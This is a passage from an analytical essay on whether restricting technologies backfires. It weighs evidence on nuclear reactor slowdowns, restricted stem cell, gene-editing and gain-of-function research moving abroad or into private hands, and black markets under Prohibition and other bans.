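Chernobyl may well have prevented a revival of reactor orders in the late 1980s or the 1990s. If so, the loss was the reactors that would have been ordered in that revival, and the growth rate of the 1970s is a poor basis for estimating how many there would have been.

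### Old reactors that stayed in service

If the town with the smoky air had banned only new wood-burning stoves, some families would have kept their oldest and dirtiest stove for another ten winters. Makarin and colleagues think that utilities in democracies similarly ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates because few new ones were coming. After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became 3.75 years older on average compared with reactors elsewhere.

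Researchers used records of incidents and accidents from 1950 to 2014 to estimate how the number of incidents varies with a reactor's age and design generation. Older reactors had more incidents, and the increase grew steeper with age. When they applied this pattern to the whole fleet, they found that predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of its average level, relative to other countries.

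The prediction uses only a reactor's age and generation, so an old reactor scores badly even if its owner has replaced half the equipment. A planned retirement date is also not always a technical limit. American licences run for 40 years for economic and antitrust reasons, and by 2018 the regulator had renewed 89 of them. A company that has already paid for a reactor has good reason to keep running it whether or not it can build another.

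The bigger difficulty is that a new reactor can replace either an old reactor, which makes the fleet safer but doesn't reduce coal burning, or a coal plant, which makes the air cleaner but leaves the old reactor in place. The figure of 318 million life years rests on the assumption that all the missing reactors would have replaced fossil fuel, so the harm from an ageing fleet can't simply be added to it. Also, the first plant with the safer third-generation design dates from 1996, so for ten years after Chernobyl most new reactors would have been of the same generation as those at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

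Ageing equipment is still a drawback of restraint that people easily overlook. A rule that blocks new products but not existing ones can keep the riskiest versions in use the longest.

### Blaming Three Mile Island instead

Poberejsky and Gex reach a similar conclusion about the United States, but they blame the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They construct a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of other countries with weights that make it resemble the American fleet before the accident. By 2020 the synthetic country has 284 reactors and the real one has 96, a difference of 188 that they attribute to the accident. These are largely the same reactors as the 173 that Makarin and colleagues attribute to a different accident, so adding the two estimates would count many reactors twice.

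The synthetic country is a doubtful stand-in for the United States because it was already adding reactors faster before the accident could have made much difference. Between 1970 and 1980 it gained 67 reactors, while the United States gained 41. Poberejsky and Gex also argue against using Belgium, Spain and Sweden for comparison, because those countries cut back too. Excluding them makes sense if they cut back because the American accident frightened them. But if they did so because of costs or slow demand, excluding them means comparing the United States only with countries that had no such trouble.

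The same paper gives a firmer figure. When the accident happened, 94 American reactors were under construction, of which utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Even if the accident caused all 42 cancellations, they make up less than a quarter of the 188, and the rest are reactors that nobody had begun to build.

The paper's largest estimates are based on the assumption that new reactors would have become much larger. Poberejsky and Gex note that patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources collapsed after 1979, and that builders started larger reactors in years with more such patents. Had patenting continued, they calculate, new reactors would now produce about 4,000 megawatts each, instead of about 1,250. They estimate that nuclear power would then supply 94 percent of American electricity and that the country would have avoided 2.26 million deaths, compared with 1.23 million without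 the larger reactors.

There is little reason to believe that reactors would have become giant, because average reactor size stopped growing worldwide around 1980, even in countries that kept building them. The estimate of deaths is also shaky, because Poberejsky and Gex calculate it from carbon dioxide emissions, at 40 deaths per million tonnes. For gas plants, this implies about 18 deaths per terawatt-hour, more than six times the *Lancet* rate.

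### Lost learning

Building something usually gets cheaper with practice. Economists measure this with a *learning rate*, the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. If cost is proportional to cumulative capacity raised to the power b, the learning rate is 1 − 2^b. At a learning rate of 23 percent, a reactor cost of $1,000 per kilowatt falls to $770 after one doubling and $593 after two.

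Lang calculated these rates for seven countries and found that they changed sign. The American rate was 23 percent until the late 1960s and then minus 94 percent, which means that each doubling nearly doubled the cost. If the early rate had continued, an American reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of the actual $3,881. Lang also estimates that the world would have avoided 4.2 million deaths by 2015 if it had kept adding 30 gigawatts of nuclear power a year after 1985, and 9.5 million if building had kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976.

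Lang assumes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power. At the *Lancet* rate, the 4.2 million deaths would fall to 1.7 million. The early learning rate is also an unreliable basis for a projection over half a century, because it comes from a small, young industry. In addition, the makers of some cheap American reactors in the mid-1960s sold them at fixed prices and lost money.

Rising reactor costs were not inevitable. In South Korea, which started building in 1972, costs fell by 12 percent with each doubling of its nuclear capacity. China has also brought its construction costs down, according to Deep Policy Lab's *Can China Break the ‘Cost Curse’ of Nuclear Power?* (2025). If restraint disperses experienced crews and suppliers, the next reactor costs more even after the restraint ends. A study that counts only the reactors never built will leave out this added cost.

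Lang does not investigate why costs began to rise, but he suspects the anti-nuclear movement that began in the mid-1960s and the laws and regulations that followed. If he is right, deliberate restraint was already raising costs before either accident.

### Why the orders stopped

American officials studied the cancellations while they were happening. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives five main reasons, in order: the sharp slowdown in demand growth since 1974, difficulty in financing, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems such as shortages of skilled workers. A 1983 federal report, *Nuclear plant cancellations*, also names demand, finance and regulation as the problems that put further reactors at risk.

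Slower growth in electricity demand can by itself leave reactor builders without orders. A utility that expects demand to grow by 7 percent a year expects to need twice as much power in ten years. If demand grows by only 3 percent a year, the utility needs only about a third more power and does not need about two thirds of the plants it planned to add.

Interest rates matter more for reactors than for gas plants, which take about two years to build and have much of their cost in fuel bought later. A billion dollars borrowed at the start of an eight-year project grows to $1.4 billion at 4 percent interest and to $2.5 billion at 12 percent. A safety rule that adds three years to construction is also much more expensive when interest rates are high, so both may contribute to the same cancellation, and their effects are hard to separate.

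By one official measure, regulation was getting faster before the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that regulators had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months by 1974, when every kind of power plant was getting more expensive. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge the earlier trouble but argue that the accident made it much worse. Utilities had abandoned only 3 reactors during construction before the accident, and they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. That is good evidence that the accident had an effect, though interest rates were also high in those years.

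Makarin and colleagues put more weight on lobbying. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies gave more to American politicians, and members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more anti-nuclear speeches, while those sponsored by other unions did not. So fossil fuel interests very probably exploited the accident, but it is less clear that they stopped many reactors. Only 7 of the 37 congressional bills that Makarin and colleagues class as high-stakes dealt with building, licensing or shutting down plants.

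### How much of it was restraint?

Only part of this slowdown was deliberate. Stricter safety rules and refused permits count as restraint, even if coal companies lobbied for them, but a reactor that a utility cancelled for lack of customers does not. American regulators issued no construction permits for new plants between 1979 and 2012, partly because utilities weren't applying for any during much of that time.

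None of these studies estimates what share of the missing reactors each cause accounts for. The table shows their totals if restraint accounts for all, half or a quarter of the missing reactors. The 42 cancelled American reactors suggest that a quarter is not absurdly low.

| Share due to restraint | Makarin and colleagues (million life years) | Same, after converting reactors to plants | Poberejsky and Gex, without giant reactors (million deaths) | Lang, steady building (million deaths) |
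|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 318 | 185 | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Half | 159 | 92 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| A quarter | 80 | 46 | 0.31 | 1.05 |

The share affects only R in the formula R(h − dk). Because R multiplies both the accidents avoided and the coal smoke, the share changes the size of the net effect but not whether that effect is harmful. If a missing reactor would have saved more people from smoke than it put at risk, restraint did net harm whether it stopped 400 reactors or 40. Counting only deaths, net harm is likely wherever the grid still ran mainly on coal. It is much less likely in a country like France, where another reactor's output would mostly have displaced other nuclear power or been exported.

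## Restricted research that moved abroad or into private hands

Research is often easier to move abroad than a nuclear reactor project. A biologist who loses permission or money for an experiment can often do it in another country or find a private donor at home. Opponents of research limits therefore tend to predict *relocation*, in which the work moves to a country or institution with looser rules. Lawyers and political scientists call this regulatory arbitrage.

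*Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt 2024), a study of gene editing by two political scientists, argues that researchers relocate only if they expect a high return from continuing their work, the rules are looser somewhere else, and they are free to go there. Any of these conditions can be missing. A scientist with another promising project may switch to it instead of moving. Moving abroad offered little escape in 1974, when geneticists agreed among themselves to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments. After the Second World War, the United States used travel controls to keep its nuclear weapons scientists from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

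Under a funding limit, a private donor can play the part of the permissive country.

### Stem cells without federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any cell type in the body, and researchers hope to grow replacement tissue from them. To start a new *line*, a population of these cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, they destroy an embryo a few days old. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to lines that already existed. States, companies and charities could still fund work on new ones. The policy lasted until March 2009.

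Bush's decision is the best available test of whether restricted research relocates, because it surprised scientists and their papers show where they worked. But it was an unusual restraint, because the policy that limited federal funding also provided the field's first federal money. The Clinton administration had invited grant applications but never awarded a grant, so scientists lost only funding they had expected to receive.

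*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts how many later papers from inside and outside the United States cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells each year. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so the counts show where the follow-up research was happening. The comparison group is 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 but that the policy did not affect. A difference-in-differences calculation takes the change in American stem cell work relative to foreign work and subtracts the same change for RNA interference.

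American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The estimated drop of 51 percent in 2001 is harder to believe, because the policy was announced that same year and a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues blame uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put all pending applications on hold. But the election was not decided until December 2000, so much of the research published in 2001 must already have been under way. Something other than the policy probably explains part of the drop.

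At the 25 leading American universities, output fell by about 33 percent on average and returned almost to the expected level after 2003. Elsewhere in the country, it fell by 46 percent and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its professors ran separate laboratories to keep the new stem cell lines away from anything bought with federal money. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. State governments contributed little at first, and none funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005.

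### Why a second study found no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead concluded from 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the papers, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than the 31 percent in other stem cell research since 1980. The table gives the shares for roughly the same years in each field.

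| Authors' country | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after 1998, so almost all the papers in a total for the whole period come from the years of recovery, and a deep slump before then barely affects it.

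The choice of benchmark explains more of the difference between estimates. A country's share of the world total depends on what every other country does, and several, including Germany and Italy, also had restrictions. As those countries fell behind, the American share should have risen, but it didn't. In stem cell research, the United States produced 34 papers for every 54 from permissive countries, while in RNA interference it produced 34 for every 37. With RNA interference as the benchmark, American stem cell work was about 31 percent behind, close to Furman and colleagues' estimate. With other stem cell research as the benchmark, it was only about 7 percent behind. Furman and colleagues distrust that benchmark because many laboratories worked with both kinds of cell, so a policy that disrupted work on one could also affect the other.

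Their own figure probably overstates what the United States lost, because it compares Americans with foreigners. An American project that moved to Israel would lower the American count and raise the foreign one. The stoves that went to the next town distorted the hospital figures in the same way. The two studies are fairly consistent if the policy caused a sharp drop for two or three years, then a recovery with some of the work done by different researchers.

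Vakili and colleagues found that states spent $250 million on stem cell research in 2007, and that publications rose in states that had started funding it early and fell in states that never did. California alone accounted for 30 percent of American papers. Its voters had approved $3 billion in bonds for the research in 2004, as *Stepping Into and Out of the Void* describes. American researchers also chose foreign partners according to the rules in those partners' countries. They worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5.

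Restrictive national laws had a much larger effect than the American funding limit. Countries with such laws produced 11 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 25 to 28 percent in the other two fields. Japan's share of the embryonic stem cell papers was less than half its share of other stem cell research, and Italy's was about a quarter of its share of other stem cell research.

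A drop in the restrictive countries' output would have raised the permissive countries' share even if no work had moved, so the 54 percent figure alone doesn't show how much did. Suppose the restrictive countries had cut their output by about two thirds and nobody elsewhere had picked up any of it. If the countries' shares had started out as they were in other stem cell research, the permissive countries' share would have risen from 43 to 53 percent. If they had started out as they were in RNA interference, it would have reached only 44 percent, so a good deal of work could have moved. The displacement rate could therefore have been close to zero or quite high.

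Whether the relocated work did more harm depends on what counts as harm. If the harm is the destruction of embryos, it is the same wherever it happens, and each experiment that moved cancelled part of the policy's gain, but the policy worked for people who objected only to paying for the research through taxes. As for safety, most of the work went to well-equipped universities in California, Massachusetts, Canada, Britain and Israel. Neither study reports worse treatment of donors or patients there, though neither was designed to detect it.

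Some researchers also found a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and did the same with human cells a year later. *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* (Hyeon, An and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method raises fewer ethical concerns, and that slow approvals had kept Japanese scientists largely out of embryonic stem cell research. The restrictions may have encouraged the discovery, but nobody has shown how much.

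### How many gene editors moved

CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method of altering DNA, appeared in 2012 and quickly raised the value of working in gene editing. If strict rules drive scientists away, more should have left after 2012.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested this with 262,377 employment records built from the addresses on scientific papers published between 2002 and 2021. They scored 39 countries on how strict their gene-editing rules were, from −2.1 for the loosest to 3.3 for the strictest. Then they counted how many researchers moved between each pair of countries each year, before and after 2012. They included only researchers who had published before CRISPR, so that a country's newly trained scientists would not distort the count.

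After 2012, scientists became only very slightly less likely to move to stricter countries. For each extra point of strictness, a destination received about 0.03 fewer researchers a year from a given country. Between the loosest and the strictest country in the sample, the difference is about one researcher every six years from each country of origin. Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers in total between 2012 and 2019, or four a year. More than a quarter of all the records show a move across a border, so scientists move often, and mostly for other reasons.

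The finding could also partly reflect where science as a whole was growing. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt ran the same calculation for researchers in mental health and eating disorders, who have no reason to care about gene-editing rules, and found no significant shift. But the margin of error in that check is just wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for gene-editing researchers.

However, the few scientists in the sample who worked with human embryos may have moved much more often than the average. The strictness scores mostly concern embryos and heritable changes, and most of the sample had probably never worked with embryos. Strict countries also had fewer gene-editing patent applications after 2012 and, less certainly, fewer clinical trials. Companies may have moved or given up, or the differences may reflect a patent boom in China, which counts as permissive.

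There is little evidence that gene editing became more dangerous because research moved abroad or into private hands. Countries with looser rules had more retracted papers, but countries that publish more usually retract more. The link between looser rules and the proportion of papers retracted was weaker and could easily be due to chance. Retractions are also a poor measure of danger, since journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as misconduct.

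The worst scandal in gene editing came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. He already had a university post in China and did the work there, so the research had not moved abroad. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Controversial work that does move to a careless country can still reduce public support for research in a careful one. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt showed about a thousand Americans an invented news story about a similar experiment. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for public funding of gene-editing research fell by 0.55 points when the story took place in the United States and by 0.91 when it took place in China.

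### Cloning laboratories in South Korea

In 2004 and 2005, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University claimed to have cloned human embryos and grown stem cells from them. To clone an embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of an adult cell. Hwang had used about 2,000 eggs and made up the results. Clay reports in *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005* that Hwang's laboratory had paid donors whom he described as unpaid volunteers. Some donors were junior members of his team. Hyeon and colleagues report that between 15 and 20 percent of the donors developed a dangerous reaction to the drugs that make the ovaries release many eggs at once.

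A South Korean national committee effectively banned research with human eggs in 2006. It approved nothing until April 2009, when it gave a team at Cha General Hospital in Seoul permission on four conditions (Dolgin, *S. Korea OKs stem cells again*). The next approval came in 2016. Kim (2016), in *Stem cell research loses footing in Korea*, quotes scientists who complained that a ban on fresh eggs had left them behind the United States and Japan.

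At least one team worked in Los Angeles instead. In April 2014, researchers from CHA University, which belongs to the same medical group as the hospital, reported stem cell lines from cloned embryos with the DNA of two men, aged 35 and 75. Scientific American's *Stem Cells Made from Cloned Human Embryos* describes the result, which followed a similar success in Oregon with younger cells. The CHA team used eggs from American donors, and the South Korean government helped to pay for the work. Moving was easy because the medical group already had an institute in Los Angeles. The team's lead researcher, Young Gie Chung, held posts in both cities, according to Science News' *Cloning produces stem cells from adult skin*.

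O'Brien-Udry and Pratt write of an "exodus of scientific talent" and add a few more examples: Korean scientists who worked on repairing embryos in Oregon, a laboratory that collaborated with researchers in Iran, and a company that opened a base in Qatar. These are real cases of relocation, but a handful of examples isn't enough to estimate how often restrictions displace research. Some may also be ordinary collaborations of the kind scientists form without any ban.

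The risk of donating eggs moved from Korean women to American women, who went through the same invasive procedure. American institutions had to get clearance for it, and nothing suggests that they repeated Hwang's abuses, so the work in Los Angeles was probably much safer than the work that had led to the ban. It was still riskier than using eggs that fertility patients had frozen and no longer needed, which the Korean rules allowed and which requires no new procedure on anyone.

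One scientist Kim interviewed thought making stem cells from frozen eggs would be close to a miracle. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* describes how a CHA team did it in Korea a few years later, with national approval. The restriction had sent some of the research abroad and had also led to a method that spares donors the risk.

### Did a funding pause send virus research to Wuhan?

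In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or microbe a new ability, sometimes one that makes it deadlier or more contagious. Supporters say this shows which natural strains to watch. Critics fear an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax. That October, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until 2017, when a review committee took over. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that, as a result, officials held up several influenza projects that later turned out to be low-risk, and one virologist, Seema Lakdawala, cut back work with dangerous pathogens when she opened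 her own laboratory in 2015. The researchers in these examples delayed or gave up work rather than moving elsewhere.

After Covid-19, a more serious accusation spread: that the pause had pushed dangerous coronavirus research out of the United States and into the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many experts accept that the pandemic might have started with an accident in a Chinese laboratory. That question remains unsettled, but the accusation about the pause is easier to check.

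The dates are evidence against the claim that the pause moved this research to Wuhan. The NIH money reached Wuhan through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York. That grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused it. The Wuhan scientists had also been studying bat coronaviruses for years by then.

The pause also applied to federally funded research abroad. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. The officials decided that it didn't, on the condition that the scientists stop if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

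That decision remains controversial because people define gain of function differently. The pause applied to experiments likely to make the listed viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and NIH officials judged that the experiments on these bat viruses did not qualify. Critics think they plainly did. In 2024 a senior NIH official told Congress that the agency had funded gain-of-function work in Wuhan in the generic sense, though not in the sense used in the rules. If the critics are right, officials failed to enforce a restraint that already covered the work in Wuhan. Evidence that the pause moved research abroad would be an American project that stopped in late 2014 and continued in China, and nobody seems to have found one.

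It would still be serious if this research moved abroad. The Wuhan scientists did some of their coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, with fewer precautions than many American virologists consider adequate. If foreign laboratories are much more likely to have an accident, the restraint could backfire even if only a small share of the research moved. Averages are also not very informative here, because the decisions of two or three teams could determine the outcome. Undark quotes the virologist Michael Imperiale's guess that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest kind of work.

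### Rules that follow the money

American officials have since tried to keep restricted research from moving abroad. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NIH and other agencies to halt or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. A 2026 policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the policy also bars federal funding for researchers in China and certain other countries, and projects elsewhere abroad must pass a check of the foreign laboratory's safety standards. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gives the foreign rules as much prominence as the ban.

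American scientists can therefore no longer avoid the rules by spending a federal grant in a foreign laboratory. Foreign governments can still fund whatever research they like, and so can private donors in the United States until Congress passes a law to cover them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, which will deter anyone who depends on that funding but hardly matter to a company that doesn't.

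The policy may be better at preventing relocation than at choosing what to restrain. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports a warning from infectious disease experts that the policy could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. That side effect would be large if the lost research would have led to a vaccine. It is too early to measure how much research the policy has displaced, because scientists need a year or more to change jobs and publish from a new institution.

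### Embryo research in fertility clinics

Since 1995, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Fertility clinics never needed that money, because patients pay them. The main federal rules on human experiments apply to studies that receive federal funds or that support an application to sell a drug or device. A clinic can often avoid these rules by offering a new technique as treatment.

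Doctors at a New Jersey clinic began injecting material from donors' eggs into the eggs of women who had trouble conceiving, and announced the first birth in 1997. Other clinics copied them. The Food and Drug Administration intervened only in 2001, after dozens of births. Researchers later contacted the families of 13 of the New Jersey children. The parents reported mostly good health, but 13 children are far too few to reveal an uncommon harm.

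This is the clearest case of restricted research continuing with less oversight. It isn't clear how much of the research moved because of the funding limit, since clinics would have sold new treatments to couples whatever the government funded. But the limit removed the main reason for a clinic to accept federal review, and it prevented publicly funded studies that could have tested new techniques before patients paid for them. The harm is hard to estimate because so few people collected data.

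Some American scientists took work with embryos to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law, according to the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, whom O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite. One treatment replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with healthy ones from a donor. A New York doctor arranged a birth by this method through Mexico in 2016. Britain had legalised the method the year before, under a regulator that approves each patient. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births and plans to follow the children as they grow. Mexico and Britain were both more permissive than the United States, but only Britain had a system for noticing if something went wrong.

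Companies that want to produce children from edited embryos are now looking for a suitable country. An entrepreneur told the writer Walter Isaacson that the clinics did not have to be in the United States, because rich customers would travel. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and according to press reports it considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed until it had shown the method to be safe. All three conditions for relocation hold here, since the customers are rich, the rules differ between countries and the equipment is portable. The work would very likely be less safe than under a strict regulator, because a country that wants the business has little reason to look for editing errors, which would pass to the child's descendants. But the restrictions would probably not backfire,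 even if they displaced some risky births abroad, because the number of births would be small for years and would probably be much greater if the large countries had no restrictions.

### Solar geoengineering after Harvard

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. A Harvard group planned to release up to two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off the first flight, meant only to test the equipment, after objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

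Meanwhile, private companies went ahead. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and founded a company called Make Sunsets to sell "cooling credits". Mexico's government announced a ban in response in January 2023, but the company continued in the United States. Another firm, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles.

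Neither company's founders came from the Harvard experiment, although people who regret its cancellation sometimes present the companies as a result of it. Iseman gave a science fiction novel as one of his inspirations, and Stardust's founders came from Israeli government research. The order of events does fit, and the cancellation may have left an opening for the companies or discouraged cautious scientists from competing, but investors could well have backed both anyway.

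Iseman's first balloons posed almost no physical danger, because they released far less sulphur than an airliner does on a single long flight. But they carried no instruments to track where the gas went, so the launches produced no information about the risks. The Harvard team had planned a similar intervention in the atmosphere, but it had an independent committee to review its plans and intended to publish its measurements.

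## Black markets in banned goods and technologies

A scientist can move abroad, but that is hardly an option for a driver whose air conditioner runs on a banned gas. Either the driver goes without or someone smuggles the gas in. A ban *leaks* when part of the old trade continues illegally like this, but a leak alone does not mean the ban has backfired.

### What a ban does to the price

Suppose the town that banned wood stoves now bans paraffin too. Households have been buying 1,000 cans a month at $10 each. A smuggler also pays $10 a can, but spends another $3.50 a can to keep the business secret. The police seize one can in ten and fine the smuggler $45 for it. Ten cans therefore cost the smuggler $135 to buy and hide, plus the $45 fine, for a total of $180. Only nine are left to sell, so the smuggler has to charge $20 each to break even.

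Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, give the general formula. If c is the legal cost of a unit, A the extra cost of secrecy, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty, competition between sellers brings the price to

P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

One disadvantage of secrecy is that black-market traders and their customers can't use the courts. A smuggler can't sue a supplier who fails to deliver, and a customer can't return a leaking can or complain to an inspector.

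At $20 a can, some households will give up paraffin. The number depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 percent. The table shows what happens at four elasticities when the price doubles. The last column assumes that households that stop buying paraffin don't switch to something else harmful.

| Elasticity | Cans sold illegally | Sellers' revenue | The ban backfires if an illegal can does more than |
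|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 841 | $16,800 | 1.2 times the harm of a legal one |
| −0.5 | 707 | $14,100 | 1.4 times |
| −1 | 500 | $10,000 | 2 times |
| −2 | 250 | $5,000 | 4 times |

Before the ban, legal shops took in $10,000 a month. In the top two rows, people buy less paraffin but spend more on it, and stricter enforcement would increase their spending further. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5. In their model, the extra money on average only covers the cost of hiding places, lost goods and fines, so it isn't profit. But a smuggler who loses none of ten cans makes $65, and heavier penalties increase the reward for those who escape them.

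A tax of $10 a can would produce the same price and the same drop in sales. The council would collect about $7,000 a month at an elasticity of −0.5, and the shops would remain subject to inspection. Some sellers would dodge the tax, but Becker and colleagues argue that a tax could still reduce consumption more than an optimally enforced ban. They also conclude that when demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), a ban is worth enforcing only if the product does more harm to other people than good to its users.

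### American Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the US constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not buying or drinking them. Because nobody kept records of illegal sales, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption in a 1991 paper from four proxies: deaths from liver cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its level before the ban, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Consumption was about the same just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

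Each proxy is flawed. Arrests depend on how eagerly the police make them. Deaths from cirrhosis respond much faster to a fall in drinking than to a rise, because a damaged liver can start to recover as soon as a person stops drinking, while cirrhosis takes years or decades to develop. Cirrhosis figures alone would therefore understate the rebound.

These percentages also compare drinking during Prohibition with drinking before it, not with what Americans would have drunk in the 1920s without a ban. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used death rates from individual states and found that state bans had made little difference to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis was already falling before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal measures against alcohol. They estimated that national Prohibition itself reduced cirrhosis by 10 to 20 percent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect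 of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, had concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much, since bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations.

Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* takes a more favourable view, pointing out that Americans continued to drink less for a long time after repeal, which suggests that the ban changed their habits. The ban may have done so, but repeal also came during the Depression, when many people had little money for drink.

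If 60 to 70 percent of the alcohol trade continued under Prohibition, an illegal drink had to do, on average, about one and a half times as much harm as a legal one for total harm to rise. Some illegal drinks were far worse, because bootleggers sold industrial alcohol that still contained poison. But cirrhosis deaths fell, so Prohibition probably reduced the total harm to health even though much of the trade continued. Gang violence has to be weighed against that gain. If Prohibition reduced drinking by only about a tenth, a fairly small amount of violence would cancel the benefit.

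### Do bans make products stronger?

Critics of drug laws often claim that bans favour concentrated products, an effect they call the Iron Law of Prohibition. They reason that the cost of hiding a product depends mostly on its bulk. If hiding a gallon of any drink costs $5, that $5 hides nine times as much alcohol in 45 percent whiskey as in 5 percent beer. The ban therefore raises the price of beer by a larger proportion than the price of whiskey, and some beer drinkers switch to spirits.

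The libertarian Cato Institute supports this with prices that the economist Irving Fisher had used to argue that Prohibition was working. The price of beer rose by more than 700 percent, brandy by 433 percent and spirits by 270 percent. If those figures are right, beer became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits, as the theory predicts. But they are hard to reconcile with Miron's suggestion that prices rose little. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 270 percent increase would cut consumption by about half, a larger drop than Miron and Zwiebel found for the later years.

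The Cato Institute also states that Americans drank more spirits in absolute terms during Prohibition than before it. This is possible, but the evidence is weaker because nobody recorded sales of spirits during Prohibition. Smuggling stronger alcohol also doesn't necessarily lead to stronger drinks, because bars can mix whiskey with soda.

The argument about bulk applies well beyond alcohol. Small, expensive goods suit smugglers, as the trade in restricted AI chips shows. But a product can also become weaker when it is sold on the black market, as cotton seed did in Gujarat.

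### Smuggled refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They also destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that put the ozone layer on course to recover, developed countries had to end almost all production by the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that developing countries got longer because they used little of these gases and extra time would reduce the cost of switching.

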